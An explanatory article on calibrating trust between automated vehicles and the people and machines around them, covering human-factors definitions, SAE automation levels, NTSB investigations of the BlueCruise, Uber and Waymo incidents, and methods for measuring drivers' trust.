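# Trust calibration between autonomous vehicles and the people and machines they interact with

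## What does it mean for trust on the road to be calibrated?

Calibrated trust matches what the other party can do, task by task and situation by situation. Automated vehicles steer, control speed and, in the more capable designs, watch the road. Some need a human driver to supervise them constantly, while driverless taxis carry passengers who take no part in the driving. People in and around these vehicles have to judge how far they can depend on them. The vehicles' software has to make similar estimates about people, because a car may need its driver to take back control or a pedestrian to wait at the kerb.

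The idea of calibrated trust comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in the field have pursued it since the 1980s, at first to help operators of industrial systems decide when to leave a task to automation. Calibrating trust in technology differs from increasing it, an aim that suited designers who wanted new products to catch on. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue for an appropriate level of trust instead. On their seven-step questionnaire, they treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign.

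### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most research on automated driving takes its definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to failure. Reliance is the act of depending on the agent. Trustworthiness is how well the agent can actually perform a given task in given circumstances. A camera in the cabin can record reliance but not trust, and one good trip doesn't show how trustworthy the car is.

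Suppose a driver on a motorway is supervising a car that steers and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead. Heavy rain sets in and the car's cameras start to lose the lane markings, so the car becomes less trustworthy. Her trust may not change, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Then a child in the back seat begins to cry and she turns round. She now relies on the car more than she did a minute ago, although her trust in it hasn't increased. Her neighbour owns the same model and trusts it entirely, but he keeps his eyes on the road because an alarm sounds whenever he looks away.

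Lee and See explain such gaps with a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skill can change what people do while their trust stays the same.

According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), studies measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, by varying how good a system is and recording how much people rely on it. The neighbour with the alarm might do well on such a test for a reason unrelated to trust. The paper also gives a stricter condition from the earlier literature, that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A driver who trusts a good car because she likes the brand has the right level of trust by luck, and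 she would keep trusting it if a software update made it worse.

What drivers say is also an unreliable guide. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, imagines a car that nears roadworks and prompts its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready." The reply may express confidence in the car, willingness to cooperate or actual readiness to drive. Feng notes that a person can be happy to delegate the driving but unable to resume it, or can distrust the car but be fully able to take over.

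### Overtrust and undertrust

Overtrust is trusting the other agent more than its trustworthiness warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trusting it less than warranted. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, or overreliance, as when a person stops monitoring a machine that still needs monitoring. Undertrust tends to lead to disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. Misuse and disuse are the usual terms and come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley.

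Lee and See give examples from outside driving of both too much trust and too little. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which multiply when designers forget how rare the hazard is. Suppose, for example, that a collision warning sounds in 99% of dangerous moments and 1% of harmless ones, and that one moment in 10,000 is dangerous. Then only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A driver who switches the warning off has judged it fairly from the alarms she has heard, but she also loses its protection when a real danger comes.

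Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving people to do whatever the machine can't. Some of the responsibility for misuse and disuse therefore lies with those who built and introduced the system, which matters when a crash report blames an inattentive driver.

### Why a correct average is not enough

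A driver can have about the right amount of trust in a car overall and still badly misjudge it in a dangerous situation. In this example, again with invented numbers, a car with partial automation copes with 99% of ordinary following, in which it keeps its distance from moving traffic, but with only 40% of stationary vehicles at highway speed at night. Fords running the hands-free system BlueCruise have crashed in this kind of situation. The driver's trust is 0.95 throughout, meaning she expects the car to cope with 95 out of 100 encounters of any kind.

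*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration in AI systems, measures miscalibration as a signed gap:

gap = person's trust − machine's estimated trustworthiness

A gap within a chosen tolerance counts as calibrated. A positive gap beyond the tolerance is overtrust, a negative one undertrust, and riskier uses call for a smaller tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10, the driver comes out like this:

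- Ordinary following: 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04, which counts as calibrated.
- Stationary vehicles at night: 0.95 − 0.40 = +0.55, which is severe overtrust.

Suppose that 10 encounters in every 1,000 involve a stationary vehicle at night. The car handles about 984 of the 1,000 (980 of the 990 ordinary encounters and 4 of the 10 with a stationary vehicle), so its average trustworthiness is 0.984. The driver's average gap is −0.034, which means she is slightly too cautious on average. Yet about 6 of the car's 16 failures occur in those ten encounters, and they leave her little time to react, since a car at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres every second. A campaign that raised her trust to 0.984 in all encounters would close the average gap but increase her dangerous overtrust when the car meets a stationary vehicle at night.

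Lee and See define resolution as how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. This driver's trust has no resolution, because it stays the same while capability ranges from 0.40 to 0.99. It also lacks what they call functional and temporal specificity. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions, so she might trust the steering more than the braking. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, for instance as night falls. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), on AI systems that explain their outputs, argues that experiments should test whether trust and reliance track capability under the conditions people encounter, which a single overall rating cannot show.

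Functional specificity may become harder to achieve as cars acquire conversational assistants. Feng points out that one voice can now give route advice, explain hazards and help with control, which makes these abilities harder to tell apart. People who trust the voice because it gives good directions might then trust the car's driving too. This is still a conjecture, which Feng proposes investigating.

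Well-calibrated trust is not enough to decide when a driver may look away, because that also depends on how much harm a failure would do. If the car handles 99% of ordinary encounters and its failures are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred encounters without a failure. A driver could correctly expect the car to handle 99% of encounters and still be reckless to read her messages.

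### Where a person's trust comes from

In a 2015 review of experiments on trust in automation, Hoff and Bashir sorted the sources of that trust into three layers, which many studies of automated driving have since adopted. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), by researchers from several universities and BMW, applies these layers to trust on the road.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, before any contact with a particular car. It varies with factors such as age, culture and personality. A trusting disposition does not necessarily make someone careless. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%.

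Situational trust is the driver's trust in the car on a particular occasion. It depends on the manoeuvre, the weather, the light, the road, how the car is behaving and how confident the driver feels. The driver in the example might trust her car less in fog than in sunshine without having learned anything new about the car.

Learned trust comes from information and experience. Some of it forms before the first drive, from the media, other people and the owner's manual, and the rest builds up in use. *Trust in automated vehicles* finds the line between situational and learned trust unclear, because drivers learn from particular situations. Its framework separates the expectations a driver brings to the car from the calibration that follows in use. Researchers have tended to measure experience in hours or kilometres, but the paper proposes counting the different situations a driver has met.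 This suits the example, because if the driver commutes only by day, she learns almost nothing about stationary vehicles at night from thousands of smooth encounters.

A driver can learn about a feature's limits without a near miss. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that trust can be based on: what the automation has done (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers meant it for (purpose). A driver who knows that the makers designed a feature to follow moving traffic has a reason to watch for parked vehicles before she encounters one.

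### What Levels 2, 3 and 4 require of the human

Whether a person trusts a car too much depends on what the person still has to do. The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere and in all conditions). SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns the level to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on one trip. The standard also defines people's roles by what the system is designed for them to do, so a driver who neglects to watch the road is still the driver.

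At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the human must watch the road at all times. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US road safety regulator, summarizes the duty as "You drive, you monitor." The driver should trust the car only from moment to moment, because she has to notice any failure herself. Taking her eyes off the road is misuse even when the car makes no mistake.

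At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving in set conditions, and the driver may stop watching but must take over on request. The driver is trusting the car to detect when it is reaching its limits and to give enough warning. Good lane-keeping is poor evidence of that, because a car could steer well and still request a takeover too late.

At Level 4, a vehicle drives itself within set areas and conditions and needs no human ready to drive, so the occupant of a driverless taxi is a passenger. *Trust in automated vehicles* concludes that overtrust matters less at this level, and that the main risk is now the less serious one that people will not use a system that works. This is plausible for passengers, who have no driving duty to neglect. It does not cover a cyclist who assumes that the taxi has detected her, or a company that sends its taxis onto roads they cannot handle.

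NHTSA states that every vehicle on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention at all times. Mercedes-Benz, which had offered a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams, dropped it in January 2026 in favour of a planned Level 2 feature. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, reports that carmakers are now focusing on "Level 2+" systems, which mimic Level 3 performance. This makes trust harder to calibrate, because the car behaves as though it needed no supervision while the driver must still supervise it, and each uneventful trip makes that duty seem less necessary.

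### Trust in several directions

So far the person has been the trustor, the party that relies, and the car has been the trustee, the party relied on. These roles can also be reversed. A Level 3 car depends on its driver to respond to a request to take over, and a driverless taxi may depend on a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who answers its queries or gives it guidance.

| Trustor → trustee | What the trustor counts on | Risk of overtrust | Risk of undertrust |
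|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant → vehicle | Safe driving, or a timely request for help | Nobody is watching when the car fails | A useful system stays off |
| Vehicle → driver or remote assistant | A prompt takeover, or correct guidance | Control passes to someone who is not ready | Needless alarms and stops |
| Vehicle → other road users | Normal, lawful behaviour | A collision with someone who breaks the pattern | Hesitation that blocks traffic |
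| Other road users → vehicle | That it has detected them and will yield | Stepping out in front of it | Waiting for a car that has already stopped |
| Vehicle → vehicle | Accurate shared data | Action on a false report | A real hazard ignored |

A machine can "trust" only in a limited sense. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (Li, Yu and Lu, 2026) studies convoys in which a human-driven truck leads automated ones. The human leader's trust in the followers is a psychological attitude. A follower's "trust" in the leader is a reliability score, which its software computes from how consistently the leader drives, how well they follow the rules, and whether they adapt to conditions such as rain. A low score makes the follower keep a longer distance. But the follower has no feelings about the leader, and the people on the road bear the harm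 if the score is wrong.

The two kinds of trust can still affect each other. In the model that Li and colleagues propose, a follower that behaves unpredictably makes the human leader drive defensively and intervene more often. The software classifies this as erratic driving and lowers the score. The follower then becomes more cautious, and the human's confidence falls further. Li and colleagues illustrate this spiral with simulations, so it is a possible mechanism that still needs testing with real drivers.

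Such a score is usually called artificial trust, meaning a machine's estimate of how likely another agent is to succeed at a task. One way to compute it is to compare what the task requires with the abilities the agent has shown so far. Because it is a number, engineers can check its calibration directly. When the software gives drivers a 0.9 chance of taking over safely, about nine in ten of them should do so. But averages are a problem here too. If nine drivers in ten are fit to take over, software that assigns 0.9 to everyone will pass the check but still hand control to a driver who is asleep.

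## How has misplaced trust led to crashes and violations?

Misplaced trust on public roads has included both people relying on vehicles that could not handle the situation and vehicles relying on people who were not ready. The most detailed evidence comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates the causes of serious accidents. Its investigators can often recover what a car's sensors detected, how the software responded and where the driver was looking. The agency recommends changes but cannot order them, and it does not assign legal fault.

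### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. A camera on the steering column tracks their eyes and head to check that they are watching the road. If the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, the car gives a warning. If that has no effect, it sounds more urgent alerts and finally brakes.

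The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a limit of Ford's partial automation system that drivers had little chance of learning about. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors have previously detected it moving. Ford chose this because sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for a bridge would endanger the traffic behind. A separate emergency brake can respond to stationary vehicles, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to detect one reliably enough to brake at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual mentioned unlit vehicles at night but not the 65 mph rule.

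On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Honda was stopped in its lane. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford's driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds. Another driver farther ahead had just changed lanes to avoid it. Neither the Ford's driver nor his car braked or steered, and the Ford hit the Honda, killing its driver.

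The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The car's records show where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | For how long | Distance covered | Alert timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s | 47 m | Running |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | Reset |
| Screen | 1.6 s | 53 m | Running |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | Reset |
| Screen | 1.0 s | 33 m | Running |
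| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m | Reset, then impact |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five. No alert sounded, because the timer counted only unbroken glances away, and a forward look of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset it. The monitoring software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He trusted the car too much to deal with whatever lay ahead. The software also relied too much on him, because it counted glimpses too short for recognizing a stationary car as supervision.

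The car had already warned the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB added these periods to his final glances away and calculated that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Ford's monitor did not add separate glances together. Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer crash-testing programme, counts a driver as distracted after a total of ten seconds looking away within thirty, and requires a two-second look at the road to reset the count.

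People are especially likely to miss rare events when they only glance at the road. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard. People who saw each scene briefly missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. Traffic in San Antonio was light that night, so a driver had little reason to expect a stopped car.

The driver had bought the Ford new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. The NTSB concluded that he was familiar with BlueCruise. But smooth driving in moving traffic was poor evidence of how the system would respond when approaching a stationary car at 75 mph. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", but his recorded glances do not support this. The Honda's driver also contributed to the crash. His blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver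 is impaired, and this may be why he had stopped.

The second crash happened a week later, at 3.16 am, on a motorway in Philadelphia. A motorist had stopped his Hyundai in the left lane to help the driver of a disabled Toyota. Another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit the Hyundai at 72 mph (116 km/h), in a work zone with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h), and both men died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19, about twice the legal limit, and she may also have been under the influence of cannabis.

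This time the monitor recorded the driver's eyes on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A photograph the car took two seconds before impact shows her holding an object that looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a volunteer in the same position in an identical car and had him look straight at a phone, and the software classed his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time. It could detect the direction of a driver's gaze, but the camera faced the driver and could not capture what lay between the driver's eyes and the road. She may have been using a phone, but this is an inference, because the NTSB never obtained the device and her records show no call or text at that moment.

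Speeding left her less time to react. The Hyundai was in view for about five seconds, and would have been in view for nearly eight at the speed limit. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she was doing no more than 64 mph. Ford sold the car with cruise control that reads speed limits, but BlueCruise could run without it, and even with it a driver could set the car to go 20 mph over the limit.

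The NTSB determined that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond to the stationary vehicles, because overreliance on the automation had led to distraction. In Philadelphia, the probable cause also included alcohol impairment. Contributing factors in San Antonio included the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda. In Philadelphia, they included the driver's speeding and Ford's failure to build proper speed control into BlueCruise.

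The agency recommended that Ford's monitors add up short glances away from the road and detect when a driver is looking at a phone held in front of the road rather than at the road itself. It also asked Ford to limit speeding and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, since drivers could switch it off. These two recommendations cover only new vehicles. The agency asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have similar monitoring, record crashes and automatically notify the manufacturer of them.

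### Uber's test car in Tempe

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo fitted with software that did all the driving on mapped routes. The operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road continuously, as a driver using partial automation must, and step in if necessary. She was a trained employee, whereas the people supervising the cars in the Ford crashes were private drivers who had bought or borrowed them.

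The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" |
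| 2.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | The software places her fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer round, and holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software begins to plan a gradual slowdown |
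| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it could not tell that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

The most important design choice took effect in the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so when an emergency seemed to call for braking beyond a set limit, the software waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It gave her no signal that this wait had begun. If braking within the limit could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software slowed the car only gradually, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

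A rough calculation suggests that full braking at the start of the one-second wait would have removed most of the car's speed. The car was then about 22 metres from the pedestrian, and at the braking rate police measured on that road, it could have stopped in about 21 metres once the brakes were fully on. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic brake because the radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the automatic brake avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

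The design thus relied entirely on the operator when the danger was greatest, but the software had no estimate of whether she was ready. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She was not ready when the car approached the pedestrian, having looked down again six seconds before the impact and up only one second before. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show that she had not touched it.

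She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. On this account, better automation makes its supervisor less likely to catch the failures that remain. Watching television at work also broke an explicit rule, so complacency is not the full explanation, but it helps explain why the rule was easy to break. Twenty-three minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

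Uber relied on its operators too, with less excuse, because it had evidence that some of them were not watching the road. It had cameras facing them but seldom checked the recordings. In the year before the crash, checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Yet in autumn 2017 it had cut the crew from two people per car to one, which let it run more cars but removed the colleague most likely to notice a distracted operator.

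The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Investigators could not tell whether the pedestrian misjudged the car's approach or assumed it would brake for her. If she assumed it would brake, she also trusted the car too much.

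Uber later restored the second operator, added a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away, and kept Volvo's safety systems on. It also removed the one-second wait. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash.

### Google's test car and the bus

In a minor collision two years before the Tempe crash, the person in the driver's seat was watching the right thing but did not intervene, whereas no one in the Tempe car was watching at the crucial moment. Google described the earlier collision in its February 2016 monthly report on its self-driving project.

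On 14 February 2016 one of Google's test cars, a Lexus, moved to the right-hand side of a wide lane in Mountain View, California, to prepare for a right turn. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way, so it stopped, let some traffic pass, and then edged back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph. A bus was approaching from behind at about 15 mph. The software had detected the bus and predicted that it would give way because the car was ahead of it. The test driver had seen the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop. The car struck the side of the bus, but nobody was hurt.

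Google supposed that the bus driver expected the car to stay where it was. This is plausible, but it is only the company's guess. If it is right, each party relied on another to yield, and their only evidence was how drivers usually behave. The test driver made the same prediction as the software and so was no safeguard here, since a supervisor protects against a machine's errors only to the extent that the supervisor doesn't share them.

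Google accepted some responsibility and ran thousands of variations of the encounter in simulation. It then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than cars, so the self-driving car's reliance on others to yield depended more on the type of vehicle.

### The Waymo and the school bus in Austin

Driverless taxis have no supervisor on board, but some can consult a remote assistant. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for these signals. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

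The car then sent a question to an assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and another followed the Waymo past it. There was no crash.

The software's first response was right, but it abandoned that response after a person who was not at the scene gave it a wrong one-word answer. In Tempe the software had relied on a human to act without being asked, whereas in Austin it asked and then gave the answer too much weight. Waiting would have only briefly delayed an empty taxi, while wrongly proceeding could have killed a child, so the software should have checked the answer against what the car's own sensors were detecting.

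The NTSB's preliminary account, dated 3 March 2026, does not explain why the assistant said no. The assistant may have had a poor picture, looked hurriedly or misunderstood the question, and each problem would need a different remedy.

This was one of several such incidents. The Austin school district had reported Waymo vehicles passing its stopped buses since the start of the school year, and NHTSA opened an evaluation in October 2025. In December Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The violation on 12 January came a month after that announcement, and the district reported another violation two days later. A software update could prevent a mistake that began with the remote assistant only if it changed when the car asks for help and how far it acts on the reply.

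### The Tesla investigations and the Benavides verdict

Beyond the four individual cases above, NHTSA looked for a pattern across hundreds of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The agency began looking in 2021, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier incidents, and closed the resulting investigation, EA22-002, in April 2024.

In its closing report on Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA sorted 467 crashes into three groups. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automated steering, and in 145 it left the road where grip was poor. The agency found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It blamed the combination of loose limits on where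 and how people used the system and weak measures to keep them engaged.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls. When NHTSA later closed its main investigation, it opened another query, RQ24-009, because updated cars had continued to crash and drivers could undo part of the remedy. NHTSA has also opened investigations of the more capable software that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, which still requires constant supervision. One, opened in October 2024, concerns crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another, opened in October 2025, concerns reports that cars ran red lights or drove against traffic. Opening an investigation does not establish that a defect exists.

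A jury had to divide responsibility for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and believed it would brake for an obstacle. Tesla argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash.

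In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The split is one jury's view of the evidence in one trial, so it doesn't show how much design contributes to such crashes in general.

### Does "overreliance" blame drivers for faults of design?

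One objection to the word "overreliance" is that it treats a foreseeable result of a car's design as the owner's personal failing. A company sells a car that steers itself for hours and tells the owner to stay alert in case it fails. The owner's attention drifts, as most people's would, and after the crash investigators name the owner's overreliance as the cause.

Much of the NTSB's own evidence supports the objection. Its BlueCruise report cites decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation, and road studies in which drivers did more non-driving tasks with Level 2 systems than when driving themselves. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. Differences between the buyers may explain some of that spread, but another study compared systems from the same manufacturer and found that drivers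 did considerably more non-driving tasks when the newer version steered for longer without interruption. By contrast, systems that share the steering with drivers tend to keep them engaged.

The official wording emphasizes the driver's role. The NTSB found that Ford's monitor did not effectively mitigate distraction, yet neither statement of probable cause mentions the monitor. In a press release, the NTSB (2026) put overreliance in the headline and mentioned the gaps in design and regulation only in the text. Someone who reads only the headline could conclude that the only remedy is more careful driving, although all six new recommendations went to Ford or federal agencies.

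The drivers also share responsibility. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, and anyone who holds a phone at the top of the wheel, where the monitor cannot detect it, may be doing so deliberately. The San Antonio driver had received two warnings within half a minute. The NTSB also states that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. For Philadelphia, this seems inconsistent with the same report's statement that investigators could not determine how well the driver knew BlueCruise.

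It is also difficult to show that trust caused the inattention in any one crash. The NTSB defines overreliance by behaviour, and the San Antonio driver's glances fit the definition. But the glances do not show whether he looked at the screen because he trusted the car or because he needed a charging station and would have looked just as much without automation, and investigators never interviewed him. The road studies make it likely that automation increases such glances across many drivers, but they cannot show why this driver looked.

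The objection is right that "overreliance" is an incomplete explanation, though the word accurately describes what the drivers did. A complete explanation also has to cover why the reliance seemed safe and why nothing interrupted it. In San Antonio, that includes thousands of miles of experience, an undisclosed limit on braking, and a timer that reset after a fifth of a second. These factors are also easier to change than human attention. The NTSB considers warnings to drivers of limited use and prefers designs that keep drivers engaged.

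### Why crash reports cannot give rates

None of these cases shows how often misplaced trust causes crashes. Calculating that rate would require a complete count of the crashes and a measure of the total driving during which they occurred, and the United States has neither for Level 2 systems.

Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the event, but manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but the data did not include whether an airbag had gone off.

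By the end of 2025 Ford had reported 35 crashes and Tesla 2,439, about 85% of the total from all manufacturers. Tesla's count was about 70 times Ford's, but 83% of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmitted automatically, compared with at most two of Ford's reports. Differences in the systems and in how much people use them may account for some of the disparity, but the NTSB concludes that its size points to another cause and that crashes are probably underreported. Tesla's count also has gaps because, according to NHTSA's closing report on Autopilot, the company mostly received data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record.

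Data on the distance driven is also missing. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles their cars cover with automation switched on. The NTSB closed that request in 2026 and marked NHTSA's response unacceptable. Mileage alone would not allow a fair comparison with human driving, because people use these systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

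Even when investigators know about a crash, they cannot always tell what the car was doing. In the San Antonio crash, the main BlueCruise recorder saved no data, and nobody could establish why. Without Ford's help, the NTSB and the police could not have determined that BlueCruise was on in either crash.

Crash records alone cannot show how common or how dangerous overtrust is, because they leave out the trips that ended safely. Suppose drivers had been looking away in 80% of the crashes with some system. This would suggest that looking away is dangerous if drivers do it 20% of the time on ordinary trips, but not if they do it 80% of the time. The Tempe operator's 26.5-second look at the console is on record because the car killed someone later in the same trip. If the trip had ended safely, the look would not have appeared in the statistics. To measure overtrust, researchers have to observe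 people on ordinary drives, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong.

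## How is a person's trust in a vehicle measured, and how does experience change it?

Cameras can record a driver's reliance on a car but not their trust in it, so researchers combine observation with questionnaires. Even together, these methods can't show whether a driver trusts the car too much, because that also depends on how well the car performs.

### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements about "the system" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable." The other five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system." Researchers reverse the ratings of those five and average all twelve into a single score.

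McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested whether the score changes with how well a machine performs. They asked 270 Americans to read about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed either well or badly. People who read about the good car scored 1.6 standard deviations higher than those who read about the bad one, a very large difference. The scores also predicted how willing people said they were to follow the system, but this willingness was self-reported on the same survey, and no one rode in a car. Twelve statements are too many to repeat after every manoeuvre, so the team also validated a version with three.

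Some of the wording in trust questionnaires suits cars badly. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) cites critics who object that "deceptive" implies a machine with intentions. Being wary also lowers a driver's trust score, although a driver using partial automation ought to be wary. A driver with a perfect score would therefore be supervising the car poorly.

A general score also can't show that someone trusts a car by day and doubts it at night. Holthausen (2020), in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, presents a scale for one situation at a time. After an event, people rate how far they agree with six statements:

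- They trust the automation in this situation.
- They would have driven better than the car.
- The car performs well enough for them to do something else.
- The situation was risky.
- The car made an unsafe judgement.
- The car reacted appropriately to its surroundings.

In Holthausen's tests, scores differed between videos of near failures and uneventful videos, and situational trust was distinct from general trust in automation. But the last two statements on the questionnaire have people judge what the car has just done, whereas trust is an expectation about what it will do.

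### Behaviour

Behavioural measures, such as gaze, do not depend on how questions are worded, but the same behaviour can have several causes. In a 2016 experiment by Hergeth and colleagues, drivers who reported more trust checked the road less often while doing another task, and *Trust in automated vehicles* describes the relationship as strong. On a real road, a driver might also look away because her phone rings, or keep looking ahead only to avoid setting off an alarm.

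Interventions are just as ambiguous, because a driver may take the wheel out of distrust or for enjoyment. In the survey *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence...*, 76% of drivers said they switch partial automation off when they do not trust it, and 68% said they do so when driving is fun.

Researchers also measure how much of a secondary task, such as tapping targets on a tablet, people complete while the car drives. Their performance depends on skill and practice as well as trust. Bodily signals can also reflect things other than trust. *CRiDiT* points out that heart rate reflects stress but not necessarily trust.

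### Comparing trust with performance

Suppose two drivers each give their cars an average rating of 5.5 out of 7 for stopping behind stationary vehicles at night. One car manages this 99% of the time and the other 40%. Their scores are identical, although only the second driver is in serious danger. The signed gap between trust and trustworthiness separates the two cases if both numbers use the same unit. *CRiDiT* converts a seven-point rating into a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so 5.5 becomes 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.10, the drivers come out like this:

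- First driver: 0.75 − 0.99 = −0.24, which is undertrust.
- Second driver: 0.75 − 0.40 = +0.35, which is overtrust.

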